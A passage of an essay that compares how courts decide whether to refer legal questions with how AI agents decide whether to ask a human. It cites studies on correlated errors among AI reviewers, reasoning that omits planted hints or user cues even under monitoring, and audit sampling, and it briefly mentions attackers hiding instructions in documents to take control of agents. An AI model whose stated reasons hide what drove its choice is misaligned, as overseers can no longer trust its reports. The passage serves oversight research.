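Most courts don't check whether courts elsewhere would find their answer equally obvious. An AI developer could test this condition by giving the question to several reviewers separately and making the agent ask a human if they disagree. Other AI models could review the question cheaply and quickly, but they tend to make the same mistakes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each model was right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. A standard formula converts *n* reviewers into an equivalent number of independent ones:

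*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. For these three models *ρ* was 0.56, so together they carried about as much information as 1.4 independent reviewers. If *ρ* is 1, as it would be for copies of a model that always make the same mistakes, any number of reviewers counts as one.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how useful different reviewers would be. If two reviewers are wrong with probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂, they are both wrong with probability

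*q*₁*q*₂ + *ρ*√(*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)*q*₂(1 − *q*₂)).

Suppose an agent faces 1,000 choices between two options, gets 80 of them wrong, and asks a human whenever its reviewer disagrees. The error rates and correlations in the middle two rows come from Hossain and colleagues.

| Reviewer | Questions to a human | Mistakes caught, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| A copy that makes the same mistakes | 0 | 0 |
| Another leading model (8% wrong, *ρ* = 0.56) | About 65 | About 32 |
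| A weaker, downloadable model (34% wrong, *ρ* = 0.07) | About 350 | About 44 |
| A reviewer as good as the agent, with independent errors | About 150 | About 74 |

Another leading model asks few unnecessary questions but misses most of the mistakes. The weaker model catches somewhat more of them, but it also asks about 300 unnecessary questions.

Choosing reviewers from different companies doesn't solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different providers were about as correlated as three of Google's Gemini models were with each other. An earlier study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), did find that models from the same developer make more similar errors. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports that model judges favour responses from their own model family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, which is another reason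 to avoid reviewers from the agent's own family.

Agreement among AI models can be much weaker evidence that an answer is obvious than it looks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. This comes close to testing whether models know what others would find obvious. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent reviewers, while panels of people were roughly twice as independent. All nine models agreed on 319 questions, but the human majority disagreed with them on 9.1% of those. Some of the questions also divided the 100 people, so the majority was not always a clear standard.

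Requiring agreement can also produce far too many questions. In a study by He and colleagues, five models applied 56 rules adapted from Claude's earlier constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the scenarios. For a rule about equality and fair treatment, the share was more than 85%. An agent that needed unanimity would ask about almost everything under such a rule, which is what Advocate General Jacobs predicted for courts that applied *CILFIT* strictly.

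### Reasons that somebody can test

Since *Remling*, a court of last instance has to give specific and concrete reasons for not referring. An AI system could give such reasons in seconds for every decision, and many models already write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Kolt and colleagues see giving reasons as a possible way to oversee systems that people can't follow in real time, but warn that the available methods often fail to capture the reasons for a model's output.

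The evidence from the past two years mostly supports that warning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that when researchers planted a suggested answer in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models are old, but tests on newer ones also show gaps. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that gave 15 downloadable models information about a user's leanings, for example on politics, and checked whether their reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 recorded one less often when the information came from a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message. They also recorded one less often when they had to infer the leaning. Telling the models that someone would monitor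 their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap. This is a problem for agents, which get much of their information through tools.

Deciding whether to look for safety evidence is closer to deciding whether to ask. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) put four models in charge of launching a system in fields such as healthcare and fraud detection, and let them choose whether to inspect the evidence first. Tafveez then changed one detail at a time in cases where the change might matter. Offering a named report instead of scattered records changed 48 to 80% of the decisions, depending on the model, but the models mentioned the new wording in only 20 to 68% of their explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also made the opposite error. When the stated risk rose, it cited the higher risk in more than 90% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases.

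A model may give much the same reasoning for two opposite answers, in which case the reasoning doesn't explain why it chose one over the other. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared cases in which the same model answered the same question in opposite ways. The steps of its reasoning usually stayed very similar, and GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with the answer.

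Some evidence points the other way. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work showing that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. That might apply to an agent that has to compare several documents before it can tell whether a question is settled, but it probably doesn't apply to one that simply carries on, because carrying on takes no written reasoning.

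An agent's stated reason for not asking a human may not be its real one, but its operator can test it. If the agent writes that it didn't ask because the sum was small, that implies it would ask about a larger sum, so the operator can raise the sum and see. Judges' published reasons may not match their motives either, but nobody can test them this way. Looking inside the model may be a poor substitute for such tests for now. Karvonen and colleagues found that three tools for reading a model's internal activity didn't help predict how an edited prompt would change its behaviour.

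The reason an agent gives for a decision can be useful even if it isn't what produced the decision. If the agent justifies a ranking by writing that the charity's handbook puts the poorest first, a reader can check the handbook. But the reader learns little from such a reason about whether the agent will ask a human next time.

### Requests from the people affected

Courts rely heavily on litigants to point out doubtful questions, but the people affected by an AI agent are often absent. Applicants to the hardship fund don't talk to the agent and don't know that it chose between two ways of ranking them. The charity would have to tell them how the shortlist works and let them ask for a person to review it.

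Such a request shouldn't stop the process automatically, or anyone who gains from delay could hold it up. It could instead require the charity to answer the specific point. Even an unsuccessful request would leave a useful record that the charity could check later.

This device works badly for people who don't know they can object. Applicants with the least time or the weakest command of the language will probably ask for review least often, and a bad ranking may hurt them most. The device also creates a security problem, because a sentence in an application saying that a human must review it looks much like the instructions attackers hide in documents to take control of agents. A separate form that ordinary software forwards to a person would avoid this, since the agent would not decide whether the request counts.

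### Questions an AI system may never settle

No national court may declare an EU act invalid, however obvious the defect. The court therefore doesn't have to judge how certain it is, and the rule works because a judge always knows when they would be striking down an act. *AllotNet* (2026), which describes a system for allocating humanitarian aid, has a comparable rule that the system may line up cases for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". A developer can enforce such a rule by giving the agent no means of rejecting anyone, however sure it is.

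The weakness of fixed classes is that an agent can get the same result by other means. If the hardship fund has money for 50 grants and 400 people apply, ranking someone 380th is in practice a rejection, although the agent has rejected nobody. Courts found similar ways around the duty to refer when they called a question irrelevant or refused leave to appeal. Fixed classes cover only the questions that people foresaw. The charity could reserve the ranking criterion for its board as well, but only if somebody had already realised that the criterion was a question of values. *AllotNet* partly deals with this problem by using a model whose weights, unlike a language model's, people can read, so a human can check why it placed a case where it did.

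Legislation can also define such classes, though they may have gaps. Under the EU's AI Act, systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits are high-risk and must have effective human oversight. *AllotNet* points out that a tool a non-governmental organisation runs for its own cases clearly falls into this category only if the organisation acts on behalf of a public authority. The hardship fund would therefore probably not be covered.

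### What an audit could establish

None of these devices reliably catches a question that nobody noticed, so an operator also needs to check the decisions the agent made without asking. Courts have no such check, but an operator can log these decisions, draw a random sample, and put the withheld questions to the people who should have decided them.

Suppose an agent makes 100,000 decisions without asking a human, and auditors check 300 at random and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 0.05 when *p* is 1%. So even if 1,000 of the decisions were wrong, about one such audit in twenty would find no errors. By the usual 95% standard, the auditors can rule out only error rates above about 1%. More generally, *n* checks without an error rule out only rates above about 3/*n*.

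| Decisions checked, none wrong | Error rate still possible | Wrong decisions in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

These figures hold only if the auditors recognise every wrong decision. If they notice only half, the possible error rate after 300 clean checks doubles to 2%. AI auditors may share the agent's blind spots, and human auditors who read only the agent's log will see the case as the agent described it.

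The auditors also have to decide what counts as an error. The charity's board might say that it would have ranked the applicants differently, which means the agent decided wrongly, or that the ranking was fine but the agent should have asked, which means it overused its freedom not to ask. Researchers can hardly count either kind of error for courts, but an operator could count both for its agent, provided the board members agree with each other.

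Even if the overall error rate is low, errors could seriously harm a small group, so it makes sense to sample the most consequential decisions separately. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 decisions each led to somebody losing a grant. If reviewers checked 300 of those and found no errors, there would probably be at most about 20 errors among the 2,000. At ten minutes each, the checks would take 50 hours.

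### Do courts show that discretion works well enough?

The reference procedure has kept working even though supreme courts mostly ignore the literal requirements of *CILFIT*. One could conclude that AI systems also need only a general duty to ask and reasonably good judgment, without elaborate checks.

This is a good argument against making an agent ask about every doubt, but little else about it carries over to AI. Nobody knows how many questions courts got wrong after deciding not to refer them, so the record may be worse than it looks. Courts also have opposing lawyers who point out doubts, colleagues who can dissent, and judgments that outsiders can read, while an agent often has none of these. A popular model can make the same mistake everywhere on the same day, whereas supreme courts in 27 countries make their mistakes separately. However, a developer can correct a model for everyone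 with one update once somebody notices the problem.

Asking too often also causes problems. A person can answer an agent far faster than the Court of Justice answers a reference, so delay is a weaker reason for an agent not to ask than it is for a judge. But agents make far more decisions. If an agent asked about 10% of 100,000 decisions and each answer took five minutes, the answers would take 833 hours, or nearly five months of one person's full-time work. At 1%, they would take about two weeks. Asking more often would also make the habitual approval that OpenAI feared more likely.

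Developers might try to prevent this by telling the agent that questions carry a penalty. Tafveez's results suggest that this would suppress necessary questions too. In 50 selected scenarios, all four models always inspected the evidence when doing so was free. When inspecting deducted 60 points, against a reward of 100 for a successful launch, they did so in only 18 to 72% of cases. Skipping was sometimes sensible. A failed launch lost 150 points and a cancelled one lost none, so if every problem led to failure, inspecting was worth 60 points only when the risk exceeded 40%. But the models responded much more to the deduction than to whether the evidence was worth it. Across the wider test, raising the stated risk from 10% to 70% increased inspections by at most 21 percentage points.

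It may therefore be better to let the agent raise questions freely and have a separate filter decide which reach a person. The filter would also have discretion and make mistakes, but it would have no task of its own to finish. Auditors could also sample the questions it held back, because the agent would already have written them down.
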